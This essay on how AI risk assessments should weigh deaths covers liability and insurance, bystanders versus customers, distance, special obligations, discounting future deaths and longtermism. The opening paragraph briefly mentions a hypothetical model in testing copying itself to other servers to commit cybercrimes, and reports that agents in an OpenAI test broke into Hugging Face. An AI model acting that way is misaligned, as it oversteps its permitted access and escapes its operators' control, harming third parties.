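Someone who gives every death the same weight may still want the law to do more for bystanders if companies have other reasons to protect their customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) distinguishes accidents that harm a company's customers from accidents that harm third parties. For example, a coding agent might introduce a bug that shuts down the systems of the business that bought it, while a model still in testing might copy itself to other servers and commit cybercrimes against third parties. Trout gave the second example the year before agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face.

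Suppose courts make a company pay for 40% of the harm it causes. A $1 million injury to a bystander then costs the company $400,000. If the victim is a customer, she bears the other $600,000, and customers who foresee that risk will pay less for the product. If they foresee half of it, the company also loses $300,000 in revenue for each such injury, so injuring a customer costs it $700,000. A company that cared only about money would therefore take more care to protect customers than bystanders. To make it take equal care by raising both costs to the full $1 million, the law would have to add $600,000 to the cost of injuring a bystander but only $300,000 to the cost of injuring a customer.

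The extra $300,000 for bystanders corrects the company's incentives and has nothing to do with moral weight. If customers foresaw none of the risk, the market would add nothing to the company's costs, and the two injuries would cost it the same.

The argument depends on what customers know. Trout reports that in economic models, companies take less care when customers can't see how safe a product is. Reputation can partly make up for this, but less so as competition increases. Competition can also reduce spending on safety research, because each company has fewer sales from which to recover the cost. In other models, companies compete to be the safest and spend more on safety than it is worth. The evidence from real markets is also mixed. Some studies find that greater liability does little or nothing for product safety, while others find that companies with thin profit margins have less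 safe products or more injuries at work.

The market seems likely to protect AI customers less than it protects car buyers. In the United States, car insurers fund an institute that publishes crash ratings, but someone choosing a chatbot has little idea how often each one gives dangerous advice. Many chatbots are free, so a poor safety record can't force their makers to cut the price, although it can lose them users. The user is often not the customer. A hospital buys the diagnostic tool that helps to treat a patient, and an employer buys the robot that works beside its staff. The market protects these people only if the buyer cares about them and knows the risk.

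Very large accidents weaken the incentives for both groups. A company worth $10 billion that causes $100 billion of harm can pay at most a tenth of it, so liability gives the company no added reason to prevent harm beyond what it can pay. Trout thinks insurance would help most with catastrophic accidents that harm third parties, and proposes requiring it for a few major AI developers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the article. The distinction between customers and third parties is useful whether or not insurance is the right remedy.

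### A heavier weight or a separate complaint

Suppose a robotaxi has crashed, and a paramedic finds a passenger and a pedestrian who are equally badly hurt. She can save only one. Few people would say she should choose the pedestrian because the passenger consented to the ride, benefited from it and could have taken a different taxi. She might reasonably toss a coin. This suggests that the two deaths are equally bad, and that the arguments for giving bystanders more weight are about something other than how bad their deaths are.

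Unlike the paramedic, the company created the danger. The pedestrian can object that it put her at risk without asking her, for other people's benefit and its own profit. Her complaint is about how the company treated her, so it can be stronger or weaker even if the number of deaths stays the same. Suppose two cities have identical robotaxis that each kill eight pedestrians a year. One city approved them after a public vote, compensates victims' families promptly and can order the cars off the road. In the other, the company simply started driving. The deaths are equally bad in both cities, but pedestrians in the second have a much stronger complaint.

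A multiplier on pedestrian deaths can't show this difference, because it would be the same in both cities. It would also give no extra weight to an exploited warehouse worker's complaint. Douglas and colleagues mention reckless driving that hurts nobody but may still wrong the people it endangers. An assessor who counted only casualties would miss that possible wrong.

A complaint works differently from a fixed weight, though someone could object that a complaint which can tip a decision is just a weight. In the braking example, if the pedestrians' complaint is serious enough, the company will keep the old brakes, exactly as it would if their deaths counted 1.5 times as much. But the company could also respond to the complaint by looking for a braking system that protects passengers without endangering anyone else, asking the city before making the change, or reducing the danger to pedestrians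 in another way, such as driving more slowly near schools. With a fixed weight, the first and last of these would improve the result, but asking the city would make no difference.

If the company can do none of these things, it still has to decide, and the complaint may then work much like extra weight. Calling it extra weight would be honest, provided the weight depends on how the company imposed the risk and not simply on the victim being a bystander. None of the arguments shows how large that weight should be.

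### What people want self-driving cars to do

Surveys about self-driving cars might suggest how much more bystanders should count than users. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. In the first, 182 people considered a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its only passenger. About 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger.

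That result mostly reflects the number of deaths, since ten deaths are worse than one on any sensible view. In another of the surveys, which varied the number of pedestrians, an average of just 23% approved of the car killing its one passenger to save one pedestrian. If people gave bystanders much extra weight, far more should have approved. But saving the pedestrian also required the car to swerve, and some participants may have objected to the swerve itself.

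The participants answered differently as buyers. When they imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying a car that would protect its passengers was 50 out of 100, compared with 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In another survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 for cars free of government rules requiring such sacrifices and 21 for cars subject to them. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan worried that such rules could lead to more deaths overall by delaying the adoption of cars that would prevent many ordinary crashes.

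*The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, used a much larger sample of nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors to a website saw pairs of outcomes for a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which people or animals should die. Awad and colleagues varied nine features at once, such as the number of victims, their ages, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians, to estimate the effect of each separately. People preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers, but this was one of the weakest of the nine preferences. They had much stronger preferences for sparing more people, younger people, and humans over animals.

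The sample was huge but not representative, since people chose to visit the site, and many were young, male and university-educated. The design also forced them to pick whom the car should spare. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) let people say that a car should treat different kinds of people equally, most did.

In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving had taken a stricter position. When an accident is unavoidable, its ninth rule prohibits distinguishing between people by personal features such as age or sex, and prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Under the same rule, the parties involved in creating the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved parties. A car may therefore not swerve onto the pavement and kill one pedestrian to save its five passengers. No finite weight for bystanders would always give this result, because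 enough passengers would outweigh one pedestrian.

The same rule says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable, and it is unclear which part of the rule covers the change to the brakes. The company could call the change general programming, because total deaths would fall and nobody would be choosing a particular pedestrian to die. But it would know in advance that the change would protect its passengers by shifting risk to pedestrians, three more of whom would die each year.

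Public preferences are useful for some purposes, such as showing whether people would buy the cars or feel that a company had treated them unfairly. A city could reasonably consult its residents before licensing a fleet. A vote can even make a risk more legitimate, although a majority who ride in robotaxis might vote to endanger a minority who can't afford them.

The Moral Machine results can't show that a pedestrian's life is worth more or less than a passenger's. Visitors to the site tended to spare executives over homeless people, and almost nobody thinks carmakers should program that preference into their cars. Anyone who wants carmakers to follow the same data on pedestrians therefore needs a further reason.

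## Whether distance in place or relationship reduces moral weight

The robotaxi company's passengers and the pedestrians they passed were all in the same city, but an AI system can also kill people on another continent. These people may seem to matter less to the company because they live far away, or because they are not its staff, customers or fellow citizens.

### Physical distance

Singer (1972) argued in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* that physical distance makes no difference to whom we ought to help. He was writing about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made at least nine million people refugees. Britain had given £14,750,000 in aid, about a twentieth of what it had already spent on developing the Concorde airliner.

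Peter Singer's main principle was that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than the child's life. The principle applies equally to a child ten thousand miles away, if a donation would save her as reliably.

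Singer said little in defence of ignoring distance. He wrote that any principle of impartiality rules out discriminating against someone merely because they are far away, but anyone who thinks distance matters will reject impartiality in that form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* has a better argument, which is that the duty depends on the ability to help. Nearness seems to matter because it usually lets us help, as when we stand on a riverbank while someone is drowning, but a person much further away who could start a rescue machine by pressing a button would have the same duty.

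Singer conceded that we may be better at judging what somebody nearby needs, though he thought relief workers and fast communications had mostly removed this advantage. Distance can still make accidents harder to assess. An assessor may not know whether people near a chemical plant abroad would hear a siren, or where they would go if they did. As with other poorly known risks, she should try to find out more rather than give each death less weight.

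### Kamm's paired cases

Comparing a pond with a famine is a poor test of distance because so much else differs. The donor is one of millions who could help, and she can't be sure her money will reach anyone. In her book *Intricate Ethics*, the philosopher Frances Kamm tried to remove such differences using pairs of imaginary cases. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance*, a set of lecture notes, quotes one pair:

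- Near Alone: A visitor to a foreign country walks past a pond and sees many children drowning. Nobody else can help. If she puts the $500 in her pocket into a machine, it will certainly scoop one child out.
- Far Alone: The visitor knows that many children are drowning in a distant part of the country. Again, nobody else can help, and the same $500 in a machine will certainly save one child.

The cost, the chance of success and the number of other helpers are the same in both cases, yet many people still feel it would be worse to walk away from the nearby pond. Kamm noticed one remaining difference, that the need is more vivid when the visitor can see the children. She argued that the feeling would survive if the need were equally vivid in both cases, and concluded that nearness itself can strengthen a duty to help.

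The psychologists Nagel and Waldmann tested this in 2013. They found that people may feel slightly more obligated in Near Alone, but they traced the difference to how directly the visitor learns of the children's suffering. When they held directness constant, distance had no effect. This result badly damages Kamm's argument, which depends on distance explaining the feeling, though a later experiment might still find an effect. Directness is also an unpromising basis for a duty, because a visitor watching the distant pond on her phone could hardly owe the children less after switching it off.

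Kamm also suggested a possible theory in which morality lets people give their own projects more weight than an impartial observer would, but anyone who uses this freedom must in return take care of what is associated with her, such as the area near her means of helping. This would be hard to apply to AI, since a company, its servers and the machine its software controls may be in three different countries. It would also be awkward for governments. Hartford, writing about refugees, points out that if nearness strengthens the duty to help, the greatest duty may fall on the nearest countries rather than those most able to help.

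### Staff, customers and fellow citizens

Relationships are a better reason than distance for treating people differently. A special obligation is a duty you owe only to certain people, because of a relationship or something you have done, such as making a promise. A natural duty is one you owe to everyone. If you see someone poison the drink of the person next to you at a bar, you have a natural duty to warn the intended victim, because you would owe the same warning to anyone sitting there.

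A company that makes care robots owes its customers the repairs it promised them and owes its technicians wages and training, but it owes strangers none of these. A government owes its citizens pensions and police protection that it does not owe to everyone abroad.

The company's obligations are easy to defend because it chose them when it signed the contracts. Obligations between citizens are harder to defend, since most people are born into citizenship and never agreed to support one set of strangers rather than another. Some philosophers reply that relationships can create obligations without anyone's agreement. Brogaard (2023), in *Moral Partiality and Duties of Love*, argues that we have duties of this kind that do not derive from impartial ones. A mother sits up with her sick son because he is her son, not because it serves the general good. It is much less clear whether millions of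 citizens who have never met have a relationship of this kind.

Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, replied that a strong feeling of obligation proves little. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick reported general agreement that people should favour their family, friends, neighbours, fellow countrymen and "perhaps" members of their own race. Singer would accept a special duty only if it has an impartial justification. Parental love has one, because it is hard to suppress and children generally do better with loving parents. When some early Israeli kibbutzim raised children communally and frowned on special affection, mothers crept into the nursery at night to kiss their own children. He finds no such justification for racial loyalty, which has done enormous harm and which societies can reduce.

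Loyalty to fellow citizens is only partly justified. The political philosopher Robert Goodin compares states to hospital doctors, because patients do better when each has one doctor responsible for them. He accepts that this works only if each state has enough resources for the people assigned to it. Singer objects that many states don't, and that a rich country can often do far more good abroad, where $1,000 may be three times the average annual income.

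A company's special duties to its customers are easier to justify, because repairs would be chaotic if every manufacturer were equally responsible for every robot. This is a reason to provide customers with a repair service, but it doesn't justify treating a stranger's death as less bad than a customer's. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that special obligations add to what we owe everyone. On his view, a company can owe its customers more without owing strangers any less.

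### Helping people and endangering them

Almost all arguments about distance in place or relationship are about whom to help. Kamm (2004), in *The new problem of distance in morality*, notes that the usual question is whether we have a stronger duty to aid strangers who are near, and that the duty not to harm strangers is generally thought to be the same at any distance. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Duties of special relationship*, draw a similar contrast between special duties, which we owe only to people with whom we have a particular relationship, and constraints against torture and unjust killing, which protect everyone.

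A company whose AI endangers foreigners has imposed that risk on them, whereas the readers Singer urged to give to famine relief had not caused the famine. This suggests that partiality justifies helping one's own people before strangers, but not endangering strangers to help one's own. A father may pull his own daughter out of a pond before someone else's, for example, but he may not drive across a crowded beach to reach her sooner.

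The best objection is that we constantly endanger strangers for the sake of people close to us. A mother who drives her son to a piano lesson has a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, and hardly anyone thinks she should stay at home. Partiality lets her spend money on the lesson instead of on helping a starving stranger. It would be odd if it counted for nothing once the lesson involved a one-in-ten-million risk to somebody on the road.

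Governments go further in favoring their own people. Singer mentions NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo, which NATO limited to bombing from the air. Its forces had no combat casualties, while about 300 Kosovar, 209 Serb and three Chinese civilians died. These governments surely owed their own soldiers some protection, perhaps even at some extra risk to foreigners.

The objection shows that the ban on endangering strangers can't be absolute. But the mother may take the same risk to drive a neighbour's boy to his lesson, and an ambulance driver may take a larger one for a patient he has never met. The permitted risk depends on how important the journey is and on traffic rules that benefit most people, not on whether the passenger is a relative.

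Kosovo is harder to explain away. If a ground campaign would have killed NATO soldiers but spared civilians, NATO protected its own people by shifting danger onto others, and many people would defend doing that to some degree. However, a ground war might have killed more civilians too. More than half of the civilians who actually died were Kosovars, whom NATO had intervened to protect, so the case gives only weak support for endangering people who stand to gain nothing.

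A government could also argue that the company, not the state, imposes the risk, so a regulator who ignores foreign victims is merely failing to help them. This argument is plausible if the regulator has barely heard of the company, but much less plausible once the regulator has licensed the system and the government taxes the profits. Goodin's comparison with doctors also counts against the argument. The victims' own state can't inspect or switch off a system in another country, so it makes sense to give the responsibility to the state that can.

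### A dam above a border

Suppose a country uses an AI to run a hydroelectric dam just upstream of its border. The AI keeps the reservoir fuller than human operators did, and the extra power lets the country close a coal station whose smoke kills 12 of its citizens a year. Sometimes the AI misjudges a storm and has to release a sudden flood. On average, these floods kill one citizen at the dam and 20 people in the country downstream each year.

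The AI saves a net 11 lives a year if the government counts only domestic harm, but causes a net loss of nine if it counts everyone equally. If a foreigner's death counts w times as much as a citizen's, the net benefit is 12 − 1 − 20w, which is positive only if w is below 0.55.

A government that counted its citizens double would set w at 0.5 and approve the AI, with a net benefit of 1. Suppose the same government can afford only one of two health programmes, one that would save 11 citizens a year and one that would save 20 foreigners. With the same weights, it would choose its own citizens, by 11 to 10, and many people would find that acceptable. The arithmetic is the same as for the dam, but choosing the first programme leaves 20 people to die of a disease the government did not cause, while its dam kills 20 people who would otherwise have lived. Someone who accepts double weight for the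 health programmes would still need a separate argument for applying it to the dam.

Counting only domestic harm also makes it easy to miss precautions that would save many more people than they kill. Suppose the AI could leave more room in the reservoir during the rainy season. That would cut the deaths downstream from 20 to 2, but the coal station would have to run for part of the year and would kill 3 people.

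| Option | Citizens saved from smoke | Citizens killed by floods | Foreigners killed by floods | Net lives saved, citizens only | Net lives saved, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with a fuller reservoir | 12 | 1 | 20 | 11 | −9 |
| AI with an emptier reservoir | 9 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

A government that ignored foreigners would keep the reservoir full, because keeping it emptier would lead to three citizens' deaths and protect only foreigners. If everyone counts equally, the emptier reservoir is much better. It remains better unless a foreigner's death counts for less than a sixth of a citizen's, so even a government that gave its citizens twice the weight of foreigners should choose it.

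The people downstream would have a weaker complaint if they had agreed to the dam in return for cheap electricity. If official rules require the assessor to leave out foreign effects, she can still report the 20 deaths on a separate line, so that the government knows what it is approving.

Software can harm people who live far from its users. Even if a company sold an AI agent only in its own country, the agent could corrupt a hospital's records on the other side of the world.

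### Identified and statistical victims

The people the floods will kill are statistical victims, meaning the assessor can estimate how many will die but not who. An identified victim is a particular person, such as a miner trapped underground. People will often pay far more to rescue that miner than to install equipment that would save several over the next decade.

This preference may be justified when deciding whether to send a rescue team, but in a risk assessment it is a bias. One argument for it is that the miner faces almost certain death, whereas each person downstream has only a small chance of dying, so the miner has a stronger claim to help. But the dam will almost certainly kill some of the people downstream, and they will lose as much as the miner would. If small individual risks made their deaths count for less, a government could improve its assessment just by spreading the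 same number of deaths over a larger population.

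## Whether harm should count for less the later it falls

The dam's floods would start killing people within a few years, while waste from an AI-run chemical plant might kill nobody for a century. An assessor who applied a discount rate to those later deaths, as economists do to future money, would count them as fewer deaths.

Discounting money is easy to justify. If a bank pays 3% interest, $100 today becomes $103 in a year, so a promise of $103 next year is worth about $100 now. To find the present value of a sum due in a century, an economist divides it by 1.03 a hundred times over, which reduces it to about a nineteenth. The same calculation for 100 deaths gives these results:

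| Yearly rate | 100 deaths in 50 years | 100 deaths in 100 years | 100 deaths in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 90 | 82 |
| 1% | 61 | 37 | 14 |
| 3% | 23 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 7% | 3 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

Suppose a plant can either burn its waste, which will kill one person this year, or bury it, which will kill 100 people in a century. If future deaths are discounted at 3% a year, those 100 deaths count as about five today, so the plant should burn the waste. At 7% they count as about 0.1, so the plant should bury it. Better engineering that cut the later deaths from 100 to 10 would reduce their discounted total by a factor of 10, while raising the rate from 1% to 7% would reduce it by a factor of about 320.

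### The Ramsey formula

Economists often build up the rate from a formula that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, published in 1928. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, explains it in detail:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate for consumption, which includes ordinary goods and some things without a market price, such as clean air. Pure time preference, δ, is the yearly rate at which people's welfare counts for less just because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how fast an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra pound falls by about η%.

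The formula comes from comparing an extra pound today with an extra pound in t years. If consumption grows at rate g, the later pound does e^(−ηgt) times as much good, because the person who gets it is richer. Pure time preference multiplies its value by a further e^(−δt). Together these give e^(−(δ + ηg)t), so the value of the later pound falls at a rate of δ + ηg. With growth of 2% a year, people are twice as rich after about 35 years. An extra pound then does half as much good if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2.

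Greaves describes a way to find your own η by asking how much of the money you would accept losing in a transfer from someone who has £50,000 to someone who has £20,000. If you would accept losing up to 60%, your η is 1. If you would accept losing up to 80%, it is about 1.7.

The best-known dispute over these numbers was about climate change. Nicholas Stern, who led a review for the British government, used 0.1% for δ, 1 for η and 1.3% for growth, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. According to Greaves, the American economist William Nordhaus used 1% for δ, 2 for η and 2% for growth, which gives 5%. A loss of $100 million a century from now is worth about $25 million today at Stern's rate, but less than $1 million at Nordhaus's.

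### Deaths and goods

Most of Nordhaus's 5% discount rate comes from economic growth, which is no reason to discount deaths. An extra pound does less good for someone who is already rich, but a person who is twice as rich doesn't lose half as much by dying. For deaths, that leaves only δ, the discount for time itself. At Stern's δ, 100 deaths a century from now count as much as 90 today, and at Nordhaus's they count as much as 37. (The philosopher Mogensen gives Nordhaus's δ as 1.5%, which would lower the 37 to 23.) Stern and Nordhaus still disagree, but by much less than their full rates suggest.

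An assessor who converts deaths into money should raise the price she puts on a death as people get richer, because people to whom a pound is worth half as much will give up about twice as many pounds to avoid the same danger. That rise offsets ηg, the part of the discount rate that reflects growing wealth. She can easily make the mistake of keeping today's price while discounting at the full 5%, which undercounts later deaths whatever value she gives δ, the discount rate for time alone.

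*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) mentions an argument that lives saved in the future should be discounted at the same rate as costs. One reason might be that money can grow. Suppose $10 million would save ten people now. Invested at 5% for fifty years, it would become about $115 million, enough to save 115 people if the cost of saving a life stayed the same. That is a good reason to consider waiting, but comparing 115 people with ten gives each person the same weight. The case for waiting also depends on somebody investing the money. A company that buries its waste because burial is cheaper, and pays out the savings as dividends, leaves no fund to protect anyone later.

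Delay can also reduce the harm itself when the victim is already alive. Cropper and Portney, in *Discounting and the Evaluation of Life-Saving Programs*, separate discounting within one person's life from discounting between generations. A worker who inhales a carcinogen at 30 and dies of cancer at 65 loses fewer years of life than if it had killed him immediately, and an assessor can count the lost years directly. But someone born in 2100 who dies at 30 loses as much life as someone who dies at 30 today.

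### When later harm is less likely

Stern rejected pure time preference, the view that people matter less the later they live. His 0.1% was the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct from some unrelated cause. Over a century, that adds up to a chance of about 10%, so there is a 90% chance that the 100 potential victims will exist when the waste would kill them. The expected deaths are therefore about 90, each counted at full weight.

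Other reasons for expecting fewer deaths work in the same way. The town near the plant may empty, doctors may learn to cure the cancers the waste causes, or somebody may clean up the site. An assessor should include these possibilities in the probability of harm, but she must not then discount the harm again for "uncertainty".

A constant yearly discount rate represents most delayed harms poorly, because it assumes that harm becomes steadily less likely. The risk from buried waste could easily rise over time. If the steel drums holding it take eighty years to rust through, a leak is much more likely in the ninetieth year than in the tenth. A 3% rate would give the later, more dangerous years the least weight.

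In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit considers accidental deaths from escaped radiation and asks how much weight we should give to the more remote effects of our actions. Once the assessor has estimated how likely the deaths are and how many years of life the victims will lose, the only remaining question is whether the discount rate δ should be above zero for some other reason.

### The case against pure time preference

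The main argument for setting δ at zero is impartiality. It seems absurd that curing the same headache in the same person should be worth less because it happens in a later year. Greaves lists Sidgwick and Ramsey among those who took this to be basic, so Ramsey thought δ should be zero in the formula named after him. Nordhaus attributed Stern's position to the British utilitarian tradition, but John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, also rejected pure time preference.

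Discounting can also rank an outcome as worse even though it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Greaves takes an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, in which a woman called Sarah could live in this century or the next. Suppose a clinic has frozen the embryo she will develop from. Her lifetime wellbeing will be 80 if the clinic implants the embryo now or 90 if it waits a century, and nobody else is affected. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the 90 counts as only 33, so a planner who discounts would have the embryo implanted now, leaving Sarah worse off.

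If a death matters less simply because it happens later, then past deaths matter more than present ones. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death in 1926 would be as bad as 19 deaths today, which hardly anyone believes. An assessor could avoid this by discounting only future deaths, but she would then know in advance that people will regret her decision. At 7%, for example, she would bury the waste, and people a century later who didn't discount the past would see that she had saved one life but caused a hundred deaths.

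Greaves says that changing one's mind in this way, without learning anything new, is generally considered a sign of irrationality. But it is hard to accuse a society of that over a century, because the people who bury the waste are different from those who regret it, and they may simply disagree.

Crooked Timber's *“Future generations” are already here* (2012) points out that there is no clear line between people alive today and future generations, because many of today's children will still be alive in 2100. A defender of discounting therefore can't easily treat everyone alive today equally and discount only the generations after them. Suppose a girl is five now and the waste kills her when she is 79. At a 3% discount rate, her death counts for about a ninth as much as the death this year of her 79-year-old neighbour, even though both are alive now and both lose about the same number of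 years.

### Excessive sacrifice

The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that a zero rate would require too much sacrifice from people alive now. Because investments grow, a pound saved today can give later people more than a pound's worth of goods, and there may be a great many of them. Arrow calculated that, on plausible assumptions, we would have to save at least two-thirds of our income for them. Greaves thinks this objection is more compelling than the familiar complaint that utilitarians ask the rich to give nearly everything to the poor, because here the sacrifice would benefit people who are expected to be richer than we are.

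Some economists reply that Arrow's η was too low. With a higher η, an extra pound benefits rich descendants so little that there is much less reason to save for them. This argument works for goods but not for deaths, because η doesn't apply to deaths.

Cowen and Parfit gave a better reply in 1992, arguing that someone can believe later welfare matters just as much and still deny that we must do whatever produces the most welfare. Any limit on what people must give up should depend on the size of the sacrifice, such as a tenth of their income, and not on how late the benefits arrive. A person who gives up half her income makes the same sacrifice whether it helps people in fifty years or in five hundred.

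Arrow's objection is also about how much to do for later people, whereas the company with the waste is deciding whether to kill them. It may have to spend a lot to avoid killing them, and perhaps there is a limit to how much it must spend, too. But a company that couldn't afford safe disposal could stop producing the waste.

A more technical argument for discounting is that welfare summed over an endless future has no finite total, so nobody can compare two policies by their totals. A positive δ can make the totals finite. The economist Partha Dasgupta answered that an arbitrarily small rate would be enough. Greaves suggests 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year, at which 100 deaths a century from now would still count as practically 100.

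### Weaker ties to remote descendants

The best argument for a lower weight rests on family ties. Most people think that parents may care more about their children than about strangers, and somewhat less about their grandchildren than their children. If these ties keep weakening with each generation, each may count for a little less than the one before. Stern rejected pure time preference but called this the only ethical argument for it with "some traction". Mogensen defends a version of it in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*.

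He first answers the argument from impartiality. A man who cares most about his wife doesn't think other people have a lower moral status, and he doesn't expect them to put her first. Similarly, someone could care less about remote descendants without thinking they are less important in themselves.

Kinship can't justify a constant discount rate, as Parfit had noticed. It adds something to the concern we owe everyone. As the tie fades, that extra concern shrinks to nothing but the basic concern remains, so a remote descendant should never count for less than a stranger does now. At a constant 1.5% a year, a descendant 500 years from now gets 1/1,710 of the weight of a person alive now. Only someone who would put one of "us" ahead of 1,710 living strangers could accept that. Mogensen considers this excessive clan loyalty and suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500. At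 7% a year, it falls below that in 92 years.

Parfit's other objection was that special relationships make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen replies with the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people think you may divert it, but not if that one person is your own child. So relationships do seem to affect whether we may inflict grave harm.

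That reply is weaker than it looks, because favouring your own child in a rescue is different from endangering strangers for her sake. In Mogensen's example, the parent who leaves the trolley alone fails to save five strangers, whereas the company that buries its waste kills people. The parent has a stronger reason not to kill her own child, but that doesn't give anyone much more freedom to kill strangers.

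Kinship also gives decision-makers no reason to discount harm to people who were never related to them. The managers of an Ohio company with a plant in India are no more closely related to the plant's neighbours now than to those in 2126. Mogensen accepts this limit for individuals and single countries but thinks it largely disappears when humanity acts collectively. Suppose two mothers who don't know each other can save two of three drowning people, but only by working together. One is the first mother's son, one is the second mother's daughter, and the third is unrelated to either mother. Together the mothers have most reason to save the two children, though neither has any reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger. Likewise, the next generation are the children of humanity as a whole, and later generations are more distant relatives.

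This might suit a climate treaty, or an international agreement on dangerous biotechnology or AI, which Mogensen mentions as similar cases, but not a company assessing one plant. Mogensen recognises that it doesn't allow a steeper discount. The world community has no living strangers only because we haven't found people on other planets, and that accident can't make our descendants matter less.

### What the experts think

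Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, surveyed more than 200 academics who had published on discounting, and asked for values that would apply over more than a century. The most common answer for the rate of pure time preference was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. One hundred deaths a century from now would count as 61 deaths today at the median rate and 33 at the mean. They could not confirm the UN climate panel's claim of "a broad consensus" for a zero or near-zero rate.

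The experts agreed more about the overall rate. Their recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%, but more than three-quarters found 2% acceptable and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%. In Martin Weitzman's earlier survey of over 2,000 economists, answers ranged from −3% to 27%.

Applying the 2% to deaths would be a mistake, and would turn 100 into 14. The experts were advising on the cash flows of public projects, and many of them would have included the effect of growth. The figures for pure time preference are closer to what an assessor needs, but they may also combine two reasons for discounting. An expert could have answered 0.1% because she agreed with Stern about the risk of extinction, or because she thought later people mattered slightly less.

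Most experts on discounting are economists. Their training helps with questions about growth and interest rates, but it gives them no special authority on whether a death in 2126 matters less than one in 2026.

### What the public thinks

In 1990 and 1991, Cropper and colleagues asked some 3,000 American households to choose between saving lives now and saving lives later. In a typical question, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people in 25 years, and the government could afford only one of two programmes that cost the same. One would save the 100 now and the other would save the 200 later. In a second question, the researchers changed the number of later lives to find out how many it would take to change people's minds.

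The median respondent judged saving one person now to be as good as saving 2.3 people in five years, six in 25 years, or about 45 in a hundred years. The implied discount rate falls as the delay grows, from about 17% a year over five years to 7% over 25 years and just under 4% over a hundred years (Cropper and colleagues give 3.4%).

Answers varied widely around the median. Forty-seven per cent of respondents preferred saving 100 people today to saving 7,000 in a century, while about 10 per cent preferred the programme that saved people later, even when it saved fewer.

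The respondents' reasons make the 45 hard to interpret as a moral weight. In the Washington part of the survey, those who always chose to save lives now had to explain why in their own words. About 31% said technology would provide ways to save people in the future, and 15% said the future was uncertain. So nearly half seem to have doubted that the later programme was needed or would work, although the question told them how many people it would save. Another 32% said one should live day by day, which is closer to pure time preference.

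Cropper and colleagues thought that, of these three reasons, only the one about technology might not be legitimate, because the respondents may have been answering a different question. The same applies to respondents who were unsure the later programme would work. Someone who gives it a one in 45 chance will want it to save 45 people, if it works, for each one saved now, even if she values them all equally.

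In *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, Frederick (2003) gave 401 people different versions of the question to test how much the wording mattered. The answers varied widely, partly because only some versions made people think about uncertainty. In many versions, respondents showed no preference for present generations. Cropper's sample was much larger, but that doesn't make Cropper's figure of 45 more reliable if the figure depends on the wording.

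A democracy can reasonably defer to what its citizens want when they are deciding about their own lives, but that doesn't justify using the 45, which concerns other people's lives. *Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) distinguishes discounting one's own future welfare from discounting the welfare of other people who will be alive later. A smoker may be unwise to care little about his own old age, but that is his decision to make. He has no similar claim to decide how much a stranger's life will matter in 2126, and the stranger can't take part in the survey.

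Such surveys are more useful for finding out what people believe about the future. If many respondents expect a cure for the cancers that buried waste would cause, an assessor can ask cancer researchers how likely that is and adjust the expected number of deaths, instead of dividing it by 45.

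## How the number of possible future people affects the assessment

If we give full weight to the 100 people whom the plant's buried waste might kill in a century, everyone else's deaths still matter. But extinction would prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later, and there could be so many of them that, if they also get full weight, all other victims hardly affect the total.

Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If 10¹⁴ people would otherwise have lived later, and each life that never happens counts as much as a death, the expected loss among future people is 10¹² lives, or 12,500 times as many.

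Operators, staff, users and bystanders then make almost no difference to the total. Saving a million workers for certain would be no better than cutting the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million. Even if each future person counted for a thousandth as much as a living person, future people would still outweigh the living by about 12 to 1. The living would count for more only if that weight were below 1/12,500.

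### The argument from future numbers

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that the most important feature of our present actions is their effect on the very distant future. Thornley's *Summary* of the paper separates a claim about how good our actions are from a claim about what we should do. Someone could accept the first and reject the second, for example because they think morality limits how much anyone has to sacrifice.

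Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set out the best-known argument that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed:

1. The expected number of future people is enormous.
2. Their lives would be good in expectation.
3. Other things equal, it is better if the future contains more good lives.

To apply this to an AI system, the assessor also has to assume that what people do now can change the chance of extinction.

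Greaves and MacAskill begin their case for the first premise with how long humanity could last. If we last as long as a typical mammal species, we have over 200,000 years left, and the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years. At ten billion lives a century, 2 × 10¹³ people would live over 200,000 years and 10¹⁷ over a billion years. Reaching the 10¹⁴ in the example would take a million years. These durations come from biology and astronomy, and they are a poor guide to how long a species with nuclear weapons will survive.

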